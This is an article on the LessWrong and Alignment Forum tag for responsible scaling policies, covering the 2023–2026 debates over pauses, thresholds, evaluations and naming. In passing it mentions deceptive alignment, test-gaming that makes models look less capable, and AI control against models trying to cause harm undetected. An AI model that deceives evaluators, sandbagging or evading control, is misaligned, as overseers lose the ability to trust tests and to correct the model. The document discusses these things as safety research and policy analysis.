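# The Responsible Scaling Policies tag on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum

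## What the tag page says and which posts it collects

A responsible scaling policy (RSP) is a document in which an AI developer states which dangerous model abilities it can handle safely with its current safeguards, and when it would have to stop until those safeguards improve. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first one in September 2023. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta later published similar documents under different names. The general term for all of these documents is "frontier safety framework".

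People who worry about AI risk disagreed from the start about whether RSPs were a good idea. They had much of this debate on LessWrong, a web forum about rationality and AI, and on the AI Alignment Forum, a smaller sister site for researchers who study how to make AI systems do what people want. The two sites share a page called "Responsible Scaling Policies", which consists of one nearly useless line of text and a list of posts. The list is worth knowing because in those posts the designers of RSPs and their critics argued with each other before anybody knew how the policies would turn out.

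### How a post gets onto the page

A tag on LessWrong is a topic label with its own page. According to LessWrong's *Tagging FAQ*, any user can create a tag, edit its description and apply it to any post, including other people's. The site's team reviews new tags and makes the final decision in disputes. Otherwise, users decide by voting whether a post keeps a tag. Applying a tag counts as a vote that it is relevant to the post, other users can vote its relevance up or down, and the tag stays as long as the total is above zero. Votes count for more when they come from users with more karma, which is points earned from readers' votes.

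This relevance score is separate from the post's karma. LessWrong's *Quick Guide to Tagging* asks voters to consider both how well the topic fits and whether the post is a good representative of it. The score also sets the page's default order, so it affects which posts appear in the default view, which stops at fifteen. On 19 November 2026, LessWrong's *Responsible Scaling Policies* (2023) listed ten posts with a relevance score of 4, then one with 3, then four with 2, ordered within each group from highest karma to lowest. A post with 195 karma was therefore eleventh, just below one with 25.

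In practice, the list depends on who thinks to tag a post. As of May 2025, the tag's history on LessWrong shows that more than a dozen users had applied it nineteen times in total, including seven times to their own posts.

The Alignment Forum has the same tag with fewer posts under it. The two sites share a database, according to the AI Alignment Forum's *Welcome & FAQ!*. Anything published on the Alignment Forum appears on LessWrong automatically, but a LessWrong post reaches the Alignment Forum only if a member or an administrator promotes it, or if its author submits it and it passes a review. In August 2021 the forum had between 50 and 100 members who could promote posts. The forum also keeps its own karma, so a post on both sites has two scores.

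### One line of text, and what it leaves undefined

The tag's full description is "As proposed by ARC Evals, and with a version implemented by Anthropic". The user elifland wrote this sentence fragment on 27 October 2023, and it was unchanged on 19 November 2026. The site's guidance is to open with a definition of the topic and then link to neighbouring tags, but this description does neither.

ARC Evals, the model-testing team of the non-profit Alignment Research Center, defined RSPs in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, a post of 26 September 2023. The team has since become an independent organisation, METR. Under this definition, an RSP specifies the level of AI capability that a developer is prepared to handle safely with its current protective measures. It also specifies the conditions under which it would be too dangerous to continue deploying models or making them more capable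 until those measures improve. METR uses "scaling" broadly to include better plugins, prompting and fine-tuning as well as larger training runs.

METR wants five components in a good RSP:

- Limits: which observations about a model would mean that going further is, or might well be, unsafe.
- Protections: which safeguards the developer needs in order to contain the risk.
- Evaluation: how it will catch early warning signs promptly.
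- Response: whether it is prepared to pause if a model passes a limit and the protections can't catch up quickly.
- Accountability: how outsiders can check that the developer is keeping to the policy, and how it will avoid changing the policy in a rush or out of sight.

METR gives the example of a model that could talk an untrained person through making a biological weapon. The developer would need to stop users, including its own staff, from getting that help. It would also need security good enough that nobody could steal the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and run it without restrictions. The developer does not deploy the model, even internally, unless it can prevent this misuse. If it can't secure the weights, it protects them as well as it can and builds no more models with that ability until its security is good enough. Promises like these later became known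 as if-then commitments, meaning that if a model reaches capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer waits if they are not.

The "if" half depends on capability evaluations, which test whether a model could do something dangerous if it tried, whereas safety evaluations test whether it would try.

METR revised its post, the source of the tag's definition, on 26 October 2023, one day before elifland wrote the tag's description and in the same week as most of the argument about RSPs. The first version presented RSPs as a pragmatic middle ground between people who want a moratorium on AI development and people who think it is too early to worry. Some readers feared that METR would seem to be recommending RSPs instead of regulation or an immediate global pause. The revised version drops the "middle ground" and adds that METR expects voluntary commitments to be insufficient.

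In the post's acknowledgements, METR credits Paul Christiano, the founder of the Alignment Research Center, with much of the intellectual content of RSPs, and thanks Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, for help with the framing. Karnofsky writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that he worked with METR in 2023 to develop and pitch the idea. Christiano and Karnofsky wrote the two highest-scoring posts under the tag.

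### Anthropic's version

The order of the names in the description is a little misleading, since Anthropic's policy came out a week before METR's post. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who works at Anthropic, shared the policy on LessWrong on 19 September 2023 in *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy & Long-Term Benefit Trust*. The policy is about catastrophic risks, meaning large-scale devastation that an AI model directly causes because someone misuses it or because it acts on its own against its makers' intentions.

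Anthropic's policy is built around AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modelled loosely on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous pathogens. Each level sets out the safeguards required for models with a given degree of danger. ASL-1 is for systems with no meaningful catastrophic risk. The explainer *What are Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)?* gives the examples of a 2018 language model and a program that only plays chess. ASL-2 is for systems that show early signs of dangerous abilities, such as a model that can give bioweapon instructions, but only ones that are too unreliable to be useful or no better than what a search engine would find. Anthropic placed its models at the time in this level. ASL-3 is for models that substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or that have some low-level ability to act autonomously. Anthropic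 left ASL-4 and above to be defined later, saying such systems were too far from existing ones.

### The posts

LessWrong had 19 posts under the tag in June 2024, 24 by October 2025, and 30 in August 2026, according to the site's index of all tags for the last figure. The tag is small for the site. The same index listed 444 posts under "AI Evaluations" and 1,132 under "AI Governance", and many posts relevant to RSPs presumably carry only those tags.

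Most of the listed posts also date from the list's first months. Of the 24 posts listed in October 2025, fifteen dated from 2023, seven from 2024 and two from 2025. All fifteen of the 2023 posts appeared between 19 September and 21 December, and six came out one a day from 24 to 29 October. The timing doesn't look accidental. The British government was about to hold its AI Safety Summit, on 1 and 2 November, and politicians had started to use the phrase. METR's post cites a speech by Michelle Donelan, then the UK's secretary of state for science, and a press release from a California state senator. An idea that began as a policy for companies was moving into public policy, which gave people who thought it inadequate a reason to speak up.

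Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, had started the main argument on 14 October by claiming that RSPs were the right way to get a pause in AI development. Then came the six:

- 24 October: Christiano's *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023), which supports RSPs but denies that they can replace regulation.
- 25 October: a long critique by the user simeon_c, who held that the framework leaves out basic parts of risk management.
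- 26 October: an issue of Zvi Mowshowitz's weekly AI newsletter.
- 27 October: Karnofsky's account of where he stood on a pause.
- 28 October: comments on Anthropic's policy by the user Vaniver.
- 29 October: *What's up with "Responsible Scaling Policies"?* (2023), a dialogue between Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, and Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher. It includes the remark that Anthropic's policy is basically an IOU on the most important questions.

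The table gives the main posts with their scores on LessWrong as of 19 November 2026.

| Post | Author | Published | Karma | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation | Paul Christiano | 24 Oct 2023 | 226 | 34 |
| We're Not Ready: thoughts on "pausing" and responsible scaling policies | Holden Karnofsky | 27 Oct 2023 | 199 | 33 |
| OMMC Announces RIP | Adam Scholl and aysja | 1 Apr 2024 | 195 | 6 |
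| RSPs are pauses done right | Evan Hubinger | 14 Oct 2023 | 162 | 79 |
| Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong | simeon_c | 25 Oct 2023 | 123 | 35 |
| What's up with "Responsible Scaling Policies"? | Oliver Habryka and Ryan Greenblatt | 29 Oct 2023 | 100 | 9 |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy & Long-Term Benefit Trust | Zac Hatfield-Dodds | 19 Sep 2023 | 85 | 26 |
| OpenAI: Preparedness framework | Zach Stein-Perlman | 18 Dec 2023 | 70 | 23 |
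| AI #35: Responsible Scaling Policies | Zvi Mowshowitz | 26 Oct 2023 | 66 | 10 |
| Vaniver's thoughts on Anthropic's RSP | Vaniver | 28 Oct 2023 | 46 | 4 |
| ARC Evals: Responsible Scaling Policies | Zach Stein-Perlman | 28 Sep 2023 | 40 | 10 |
| Anthropic: Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy | Zac Hatfield-Dodds | 20 May 2024 | 25 | 21 |

Karma is a poor guide to which side won the argument over RSPs. Christiano's defence of them scored highest, but simeon_c's attack also did well, and an April Fools' Day post came third. Hubinger's post drew by far the most comments, with 73 in October 2025 and 79 by April 2026. The link to METR's own definition, the document under debate, got less than a fifth of the karma of Christiano's commentary on it.

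Readers have also kept voting. Between June 2024 and November 2026, Anthropic's *Reflections* post fell from 40 karma to 25, and the April Fools' post rose from 178 to 195. These changes don't clearly show that readers have soured on Anthropic, because a few strong votes could account for most of them, and Christiano's post, which praises Anthropic's policy, rose by 12 over the same period.

The Alignment Forum's selection is narrower than LessWrong's and has a different slant, representing Anthropic's side rather better than its critics'. In April 2026 the AI Alignment Forum's *Responsible Scaling Policies* (2023) listed six posts. Christiano's had the most karma on that forum, 103, compared with 64 for Hubinger's and 46 for simeon_c's. Hatfield-Dodds had posted the other three, all statements from Anthropic: the announcement of the first policy, chief executive Dario Amodei's prepared remarks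 for the UK summit, and the announcement of a revised policy in 2024. The page did not include Karnofsky's post or the dialogue between Habryka and Greenblatt. The critique by simeon_c had one comment there, compared with 35 on LessWrong.

### What is missing

Posts are tagged by hand, which tends to make the list uneven. In October 2025 it covered the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, but had no post on Google DeepMind's, which dates from 2024. It also had no survey comparing the companies' documents, although such surveys existed by late 2024. A few of the listed posts were only loosely related to the subject, including one on how companies were keeping their promises about reporting security vulnerabilities.

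The larger gap concerns 2026. On 24 February 2026 Anthropic introduced version 3.0 of its policy, which dropped commitments that many forum members had considered central. Karnofsky, who by then worked at Anthropic and had led the rewrite, defended the change on LessWrong, and Mowshowitz responded there with *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). These are probably the most important posts on RSPs since 2023, and it is unclear whether either has the tag. Six posts were added to the list between October 2025 and August 2026, but the index gives only the total. None of the fifteen posts in the default view of November 2026 is from that year, but 2026 posts could still have the tag. Under the page's ordering, a post with a relevance score of 1 would not appear among the fifteen however much karma it had, and a post with a score of 2 would need more than 66 karma.

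In November 2026, the page's default view showed no posts later than May 2024, though the full list may contain some. Anthropic's policy had reached version 3.3 by that November.

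## Is a responsible scaling policy a conditional pause?

In *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023), the most commented-on post under the tag, Evan Hubinger argued that people who want to pause AI development should campaign for good RSPs, because an RSP is a pause with conditions attached. Christiano and Karnofsky backed RSPs later the same month but conceded that a worldwide, enforced pause would be safer. All three were counting on governments to follow companies' lead, so what governments did next is probably the best test of the argument.

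Hubinger opens his post by disclosing his conflict of interest. At Anthropic he worked on "model organisms of misalignment" (models that researchers train to misbehave to study the misbehaviour), and he had helped draft the company's RSP. Before joining Anthropic, he spent three years at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation. He told commenters that the post gave his own views, not necessarily Anthropic's.

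### Hubinger's argument

The argument starts from the premise that a pause has to end, so its advocates presumably have in mind some condition for resuming development. People with no such condition want a stop, which Hubinger sympathised with but didn't think was realistic yet.

An RSP can make anything a pause advocate wants to see a condition for resuming work. Hubinger thought that even a full stop would most likely come about through an RSP with thresholds that are essentially impossible to meet. He called "enact an RSP" a concrete demand, unlike "pause", which he found nebulous.

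He also thought that companies and governments would agree to an RSP more readily, because they are more willing to give up potential future value than value they already have. An RSP's strictest conditions apply only to more powerful future models, so promising to meet them requires little sacrifice today. People who doubt that language models will ever become dangerous can also agree, because the conditions will never take effect if they are right.

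Finally, he expected voluntary adoption to lead to regulation. If 80% of companies have committed to safety standards and the other 20% are continuing without them, the obvious step is for governments to make the rest comply, which Hubinger thought they were very good at. He also argued that US presidents who get bills through Congress tend to gain political capital rather than use it up, so a modest early win should make the next one easier.

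The last two premises depend on each other more than the post makes explicit. A promise about future models is easy to make only until those models arrive. The company would then be giving up present value, so it has the same reason to resist a pause that it had at the start. Hubinger's argument therefore requires the law to be in place before then.

### The success story, in order

Hubinger described one way that things could go well. He said it wasn't the only one, or what he expected by default.

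1. Companies publish RSPs in which they commit to stop scaling when their models reach particular capabilities, and to resume only when they hit targets for safety, alignment and security.
2. While models are fairly weak, capability evaluations do almost all the work, by showing that a model couldn't take over even if it tried.
3. For stronger models, every RSP admits that nobody yet knows which tests could demonstrate safety.
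4. Governments see the system in place at the companies and use it as the basis for hard regulation.
5. Before anyone builds a model that might be capable of takeover, researchers work out "understanding-based" evaluations. These test whether a developer understands a model well enough to rule out problems such as deceptive alignment, where the model behaves well only as a pretence.
6. Governments make these tests a condition of scaling any model that might be capable of takeover.
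7. Developers then either get good enough at mechanistic interpretability (working out what is going on inside a neural network) to pass, or they are stuck until they do, and have to move resources from scaling to interpretability.

Only the last step looks much like what pause campaigners were asking for. At the earlier steps, a company that gets its safeguards ready in time never has to stop. The last step needs a law and a kind of test that didn't exist.

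Hubinger was open about the missing test. When the commenter aysja objected that demanding concrete criteria too early would push people to pretend they understood more than they did, Hubinger replied that every success story has to assume a solution to some unsolved problem, and that it was unfair to criticise his for doing so. Another commenter argued that work should resume when scientists have a much clearer idea of how to build advanced AI without a large risk of extinction, and that a call for a pause has to stay vague because nobody can yet turn that condition into a benchmark.

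Joe Collman, another commenter, objected to Hubinger's plan to make understanding-based tests mandatory "once" they were solid, because whether the tests are necessary doesn't depend on whether they exist. Hubinger answered that any version written in 2023 would be too easy to game, so an RSP should leave an explicit gap. A reasonable alternative in the same comments was for a company to commit to passing a test of understanding without specifying the test, for instance by naming researchers who must approve the test first. That policy would be a pause by default, since the company couldn't proceed until somebody had invented the test. Hubinger's gap leaves open what happens if a dangerous model is developed before the test.

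### Christiano and Karnofsky wanted more and would settle for less

Christiano wrote that he had been spending time refining RSPs and advocating for them. He thought the safest action in an ideal world would be to pause immediately until developers were better prepared. He wrote that even very good RSPs would reduce risk less than a global, long-lasting, effectively enforced pause on training models and producing some computing hardware. But such a pause would have major drawbacks and seemed unlikely without much clearer evidence of danger, so he didn't want it to be the only option. He thought RSPs could provide most of the benefit. Since current risk was low, he found it defensible for a company to continue development if it had a good enough plan for detecting and reacting to increasing risk.

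He was less sure about a pause on large training runs in the West alone. If chip production continued, developers might catch up quickly after the pause by using more hardware, and in the meantime work might move to countries with laxer rules. One reader replied that the research group AI Impacts had found no historical analogues for this kind of hardware overhang.

Christiano thought regulation was still needed, because not every company would adopt a voluntary policy, outside oversight would be weak, and the public should demand more safety than companies would volunteer. He expected RSPs to help by giving regulators something to improve on, showing them what companies already did, and making serious precautions seem legitimate. If he thought RSPs made effective regulation harder to get, he would have significant reservations about them. He noted that he wasn't an expert on this and was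 relying partly on the impressions of people who knew more about policy.

Karnofsky disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI through his spouse. He estimated a 10% to 90% risk of a world run by misaligned AI, or something about as bad, if developers built advanced AI relatively soon on the existing path. He said that if everyone shared his views, the world would pause immediately and then move forward in small steps with further pauses between them, possibly for decades.

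He was reluctant to campaign for this because the campaign might only partly succeed. A government might ban large training runs but let chips and algorithms keep improving, so that progress would be extraordinarily fast when the ban ended. Or the rules might have so many loopholes that only careful people obeyed them. He gave two examples of where he drew the line, with little confidence in either. He would probably welcome a moratorium passed by the US Congress with broad public support, even if enforcement was weak at first, but he would oppose one that rested on executive orders the next administration was likely to overturn.

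Karnofsky defended RSPs as a way to build a coalition. Some people think the risks are far-fetched, some think the risks are real but that developers will cope, and some care most about staying ahead of other countries. None of these groups will support an immediate pause, but all of them might agree that a pause would be right under certain conditions, and they could then argue about what the conditions should be. He called RSPs a "robustly good compromise", and a critic replied that the strong pushback they had already received showed otherwise. The critic had a point, though most of that pushback came from people who wanted more than RSPs, and the compromise was mainly meant to win over people who wanted less.

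In a comment on Hubinger's post, someone who worked at the AI safety group Redwood Research gave a ranking close to what Christiano and Karnofsky believed. The best option was a "hardcore" pause that stopped progress in hardware, then in algorithms, then in scaling, and lasted perhaps twenty years. Good RSPs were worse than that, but probably much better than having one company stop scaling. On this view, RSPs are the better choice only if the hardcore pause is unachievable, and much of the argument in the comments was about whether saying it was unachievable helped make it so.

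### The objections, and how Hubinger answered

Akash Wasil thought the debate had a motte-and-bailey problem, in which people advance an ambitious claim and retreat to an easier one when challenged. The attractive RSP was an ideal one that would specify the tests and what the company would do if a model failed them, give reasons to believe the safeguards would work, and include some way to deal with competitors who ignored such rules. Wasil found the actual RSPs vague on nearly all of these points, and he read Anthropic's plan for the most dangerous systems as a request to trust the company to work it out later. His main fear was that policymakers would think too highly of RSPs.

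Hubinger replied that he had deliberately described a success story, and that his post listed ways it could fail. That is a fair defense of the post, but it doesn't really answer Wasil, who had complained about the gap between the story and the document Anthropic had published. Hubinger told another critic in the same comments that he mostly didn't want to discuss Anthropic's RSP there. A different commenter answered Wasil more directly, saying that nobody knew how to write the ideal policy and that Wasil couldn't do much better himself. Wasil thought he probably could, with a week or two and some advisers, but said it hardly mattered, because if nobody could write a good enough RSP, governments needed to hear that.

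The exchange about the six-month pause was shorter and made more progress. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, had published an open letter calling on developers to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Hubinger wrote that nobody liked or was advocating this proposal. The user jaan, in *All of jaan's Comments + Replies*, said he was "very much willing to defend that". Hubinger asked how much longer than six months the pause would last, and what would end it. jaan conceded that the criteria for ending it might well resemble RSPs, but wanted a moratorium on scaling until there were RSPs widely acceptable internationally.

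The two roughly agreed about what should end a pause, but disagreed about what developers should do while people worked out the details. Under an RSP, developers keep scaling until a test result requires them to stop, whereas jaan wanted them to stop until the rules were in place. jaan thought RSPs legitimised the assumption that the next step up in scale was safe. Hubinger accepted that they mostly did assume this, and said he would be very surprised if the next generation of models posed a substantial existential risk. If it did, he said, "we've mostly already lost", since no suitable regulation was anywhere near ready. jaan shared the intuition about the next generation, but didn't trust anyone's intuitions enough to put the risk of killing everyone below 1%, or 80 million expected deaths, for each tenfold increase in computing power.

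Collman objected to the name because it implies that scaling will continue, just as "responsible fishing policy" implies that fishing will continue. He wanted the word "scaling" removed. He also suggested that each company write separate policies for what it would do alone and what it would do under an international agreement. Hubinger thought antitrust law ruled this out at the time. In a 2026 revision, Anthropic nevertheless separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and also dropped its commitment to pause.

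The complaint that caused the most resentment was that RSP advocates were undercutting calls for a moratorium. Wasil argued that the odds of getting one depend on what people say about it, so each time Anthropic or the Alignment Research Center called it unrealistic, it became less realistic. Hubinger answered that he was glad people were making strong demands, that he favoured pausing or stopping AI development, and that RSPs should come alongside measures such as a moratorium or a licensing regime. But when another commenter said that pause supporters had actionable options, such as protesting and writing to Congress, Hubinger replied that it would be better to spend that energy advocating for good RSPs. This is more or less what the critics accused RSP advocates of doing. In comments elsewhere, he defended his position by arguing that putting RSPs into policy early would make it "easier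 not harder" to get better regulation later. He suspected that the critic he was answering disagreed because they expected AI to advance too fast for there to be a later chance to regulate it.

The same argument resumed in 2026 in the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Oliver Habryka estimated that around 60% of the AI safety community's talent and funding had gone into plans built on evaluations and commitments, and said that politicians had shown less appetite for these than for more direct measures, such as making developers liable for harm. Karnofsky disagreed, saying he had seen roughly no appetite for limiting the size of training runs. He thought recent history was even stronger evidence against the "pause now" movement than against RSPs. Neither can know what politicians would have done if the community had spent those years asking for something else.

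### Did voluntary policies become law?

In early 2025 a reader reviewed Hubinger's post for LessWrong's annual look back at old posts. The reviewer judged it mostly reasonable in retrospect, but thought companies were unlikely to pause voluntarily for as long as it took to reach a broadly reasonable level of safety. The reviewer therefore thought "Voluntary RSPs are pauses done right" was wrong, while "RSPs via (international) regulation are pauses done right" could be roughly right. The plan also looked worse to the reviewer than it had in 2023. The reviewer saw no likely path to 80% of companies having a reasonable RSP in time, and even Anthropic hadn't yet written its requirements for ASL-4, about a year and a half after publishing its policy. The reviewer considered the EU's AI Act the closest thing to binding regulation, but thought it might not last because the EU has limited leverage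 over technology companies.

Hubinger replied that he had emphasised regulation about as strongly as possible, since his story required governments to step in. The reviewer agreed that he had emphasised it, but said the problem was the title. That seems right to me, because the title makes a claim about RSPs in general that the text supports only for compulsory ones.

In a 2026 comment on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Hubinger wrote that the case for RSPs had always depended heavily on their becoming regulation. He thought this was now "extremely unlikely to happen", so people should lower their expectations of RSPs.

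As a description of the law in late 2026, this is too pessimistic about the form of RSPs but about right on the substance. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes company frameworks as a foundation for California's SB-53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. Karnofsky agreed that a good part of the most promising regulation amounted to having "an RSP-ish policy", but he didn't think any of it came close to requiring ambitious safeguards or a pause under stated conditions. A commenter on his post pointed to an exception in the EU's Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act. Under the Code, a developer continues with a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. On paper that is a conditional pause, but the developer makes the determination itself, using much the same methods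 as in an RSP. None of these rules makes scaling depend on understanding what goes on inside a model.

Karnofsky's explanation is that governments find it much easier to require what companies already do than what no company does yet. Companies were already publishing frameworks when the laws were written, so lawmakers could easily require them to.

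## Can tests and thresholds keep the risk low?

Lawmakers who copy company frameworks also copy their method of testing models for dangerous abilities and tying safeguards to thresholds. In *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong*, simeon_c, who founded the AI risk organisation SaferAI, argued that this method was unsound. He thought the designers of RSPs had worked from first principles and paid little attention to existing knowledge about risk management.

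### Thresholds without a stated level of risk

In ordinary risk management, as in the international standard ISO 31000, an organisation first decides how much risk it will accept. It then looks for everything that could go wrong, estimates how likely and how bad each outcome is, and compares the estimates with its limit. It reduces any risk that exceeds the limit, keeps monitoring, and repeats the process when circumstances change.

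In the comments under his post, simeon_c said the tests were the one part of RSPs he would keep. He objected that nobody had stated an acceptable level of risk. Anthropic had called accidental catastrophes "unlikely", which he said could mean one in ten or one in a thousand. He also objected that nobody had searched broadly for ways things could go wrong, although tools for this exist and take a few days to run. He criticized METR for publishing a graph with a "Safe Zone", which implied that ASL-3 safeguards were sufficient without any estimate of the remaining risk.

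One commenter replied that nobody knows how to put a number on these risks. Experts could give a minimum by listing the failures they understood, but not a maximum. The commenter thought that asking for a number would suggest somebody could supply one, and that a wrong number would be worse than a vague statement. simeon_c agreed that the first estimates would probably be overconfident, as he thought they had been in the nuclear industry. But he expected good forecasters to account for their own ignorance, so their estimates would show how little developers understood. He also wanted other kinds of safety analysis to check the numbers.

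This seems a good answer in principle, but it works only if companies are willing to publish what the forecasters find. simeon_c doubted they were willing, because he thought a real risk assessment would probably show that they should stop.

He asked for smaller changes than his criticism might suggest: a different name, an admission that RSPs were insufficient, and a link to an account of what would be sufficient. He also wanted readers to be able to distinguish a policy from "voluntary safety commitments". He estimated that five people could produce a solid first version of a proper framework in six months.

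Supporters of RSPs often said the first versions would improve. simeon_c asked them for an example, from any field, of a framework that had changed greatly within five years without an accident. He said aviation and nuclear safety had taken decades and had improved after disasters. Karnofsky answered that individual companies often revise their policies faster than industries revise their standards. He was right about the speed, since Anthropic was on version 3.3 about three years after its first policy. But simeon_c had wanted evidence that the policies would become more ambitious, and version 3.0 dropped commitments.

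In later comments, simeon_c said that RSPs had made a confused notion of "risk threshold" the standard, that policy discussions then couldn't fix it, and that the EU's Code of Practice was flawed as a result. He thought people were using the term for both a measurement that stands in for risk, such as a test score, and the amount of risk an organisation is willing to accept. A company that sets a threshold for a test score has implicitly accepted some probability of disaster, but readers can't tell how much. He added that a company could also set thresholds for other measurements, such as the number of bioterrorists it catches each year getting past its model's safeguards.

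### What a test can miss

Hubinger's defence of RSPs relied on capability evaluations, which he thought researchers could already do well, unlike safety evaluations. He expected most dangerous abilities to be highly correlated, so it would be fine to measure whichever ones were easiest to explain to policymakers. A commenter objected that the correlation would no longer hold once companies were trying to pass the evaluations, because they would train their models to do badly at the tested abilities specifically, while the untested ones could keep improving.

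Testers also have to bring out a model's full abilities. If the danger is misuse, they need methods as effective as any that users will invent after release. In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, Christiano nevertheless gave a more than 90% chance that Anthropic's ASL-3 threshold would trigger before an irreversible catastrophe. A commenter who had helped draft the testing method basically agreed, but said that the details mattered. A model could pass a task by succeeding just 10% of the time, and testers spent about $1,000 of computing per task and first fine-tuned the model on similar tasks. These choices make the threshold more likely to trigger early.

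Tests and thresholds don't help with dangers that nobody has thought to test for. One critic of Hubinger's post wanted strong evidence that there were no such dangers, and a pause if nobody could provide it. Hubinger agreed that this was a serious problem and said it was why he wanted understanding-based tests. Until those tests exist, an RSP can do little about these dangers.

Christiano faced the same objection in the comments on his own post. He called unknown dangers a "totally valid basis for concern", and said he would personally vote for a lower threshold than ASL-3 or for stricter protections on any system bigger than LLaMA, a 2023 model from Meta. But he thought that critics couldn't shift the burden of proof just by saying it had shifted, and that governments wouldn't act on the mere possibility of unknown dangers. The critic replied that developers were likely to take more confidence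 from passing tests for known problems than they should. Christiano is probably right about persuading governments, but that doesn't reduce the unknown dangers.

The commenter aysja thought it was too early to demand concrete criteria, and also feared that researchers under pressure to produce measurable results would study what was easy to measure and neglect the hard problem of finding out what predicts a system's behaviour.

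*Vaniver's thoughts on Anthropic's RSP* made more practical criticisms. Vaniver praised Anthropic for promising to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, and for making one person responsible for ensuring that it met its commitments. The main criticism was that testing can prove that a model has an ability but not that it lacks one. Timing was another problem, because a developer doesn't know that a model needs ASL-3 security until it has tested the model, and by then the model already exists in a company with ASL-2 security. If the company then halted work to improve security, thieves might infer that it had something worth stealing.

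A commenter replied that Anthropic had solved this with safety buffers. Anthropic designs its tests to trigger somewhat below the level of ability it is worried about, so it has time to put the stronger safeguards in place. Vaniver thought buffers helped, but that the policy still didn't settle whether, for example, Anthropic should go ahead with ASL-2 security if its researchers see a 10% chance that the next fourfold increase in scale will produce an ASL-3 model. The commenter considered this an engineering problem, because more sensitive tests could make the chance of a missed warning as low as anyone liked. That is true of abilities that increase gradually, but Vaniver was worried about ones that appear suddenly.

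Vaniver also suspected that the system might handle the move from ASL-2 to ASL-3 well and then fail at ASL-4, after the earlier success had persuaded everyone that it worked.

### Tests that companies want to pass

In *What's up with "Responsible Scaling Policies"?*, a discussion with Greenblatt, Habryka feared that an AI company would end up with permission to scale as long as it passed some safety benchmark. He didn't think anyone could design a benchmark that would withstand both much smarter AI systems and billions or trillions of dollars of economic pressure.

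Greenblatt was fairly confident about the narrower task of noticing when models start to become dangerous. He thought that if a developer scaled up in steps of a quarter of a GPT generation, researchers could build a test that raised the alarm while the risk of doom was still below 1%, though getting it below 0.1% might be harder. Habryka accepted that such a test could work for a "randomly sampled" system, but not for one that a company had selected because it passed. Greenblatt then agreed that benchmarks for when to move forward were "very tricky". He claimed only that tests could rule out ASL-4 abilities, and he wasn't sure that even these tests would stay reliable under heavy pressure to make a model look less capable than it was.

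So they disagreed less about tests than it first appeared. They disagreed more about what a company could do once it had a dangerous model. Greenblatt favoured "control", which means countermeasures that stop an AI from doing serious harm undetected, even if it tries. He gave a 70% chance that developers could make good control arguments for the first AIs able to transform the economy, cutting risk by a factor of three to five while making the models perhaps half as useful. He thought that adding other kinds of testing might cut risk by a factor of five to fifteen. He also said that control gets harder as models get stronger. Habryka expected control to be much harder than Greenblatt did, but they ran out of time to argue about it.

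Greenblatt later said he had become somewhat more cynical. He no longer expected companies to commit in advance to specific tests that they couldn't game. He suggested that they instead commit to having an outside reviewer see their internal evidence and publicly state the level of risk. This is close to what simeon_c had asked for, except that the number would come from the reviewer rather than the company.

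### How much risk a tenfold cut would leave

Christiano estimated that a very good RSP, implemented effectively, might cut risk tenfold. In the same post he conceded that people could reasonably complain that it is not "responsible" for private companies to cause a 1% risk of extinction. If 1% remains after a tenfold cut, the risk without the policy would be about 10%. With eight billion people alive, a 1% risk of extinction amounts to 80 million expected deaths, the figure jaan gives.

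Others expected a smaller reduction in risk. Greenblatt thought a fivefold reduction seemed "pretty doable", though he wasn't sure, and he put the starting risk higher than Christiano did. A commenter on Christiano's post called the tenfold figure "wild" and settled on a factor of about 1.25 after some argument. The table applies each factor to the same 10% starting risk.

| Estimate | Cut in risk | Risk that remains | Expected deaths |
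|---|---|---|---|
| No policy | None | 10% | 800 million |
| Commenter | 1.25-fold | 8% | 640 million |
| Greenblatt | Fivefold | 2% | 160 million |
| Christiano | Tenfold | 1% | 80 million |

The gap comes largely from how often people expect the response to a detected danger to succeed. Call the starting risk *b*, the chance that tests give warning in time *c*, and the chance that people then manage the danger *m*. If those are the only ways to avoid the catastrophe, the remaining risk is *b*(1 − *cm*). Cutting the risk tenfold requires *cm* to be 0.9. If tests give timely warning in 90% of cases, the response must always work; at 95%, it must work about 95% of the time.

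Christiano explained that his figure reflected the chance of getting evidence before a catastrophe, assuming a very good response. The response he had in mind was international regulation, with export controls on countries that refused to join, so the figure doesn't describe a voluntary company policy. He thought most of the risk came from failing to manage dangers that people had already seen. Even with good evidence of the danger, he gave perhaps a 50% chance of holding off AI development for many years if nobody could solve the safety problem. With *c* at 0.9 and *m* at 0.5, the risk falls by less than half.

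The tenfold figure also leaves out some of Christiano's worries. A commenter pointed out that he had elsewhere given a 15% chance that humanity would ruin its future in some other way during rapid technological change, for example by creating a permanent dystopia. Christiano agreed that an RSP couldn't address this.

These numbers are why the name caused so much argument. simeon_c said that several experts he had spoken to put the catastrophic risk from ASL-3 systems at 1%, and that accepting such a risk should be called "catastrophic scaling". Habryka disliked the name because it suggested that someone already knew how to scale responsibly, and he proposed "Conditional Pause Commitments" instead. Greenblatt also preferred that name but noted that it left out the safeguards. Habryka also found METR's definition confused, because reality determines which abilities a developer can handle safely,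 so a policy can't specify them. Greenblatt suggested changing the definition to refer to the abilities a developer *claims* it can handle safely.

Christiano saw some value in a company having to defend the word "responsible" in public, but accepted that the name might be wrong if it gave people a false sense of security. He cared more about whether companies spelled out their tests, safeguards and responses.

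### How dangerous is "Critical"?

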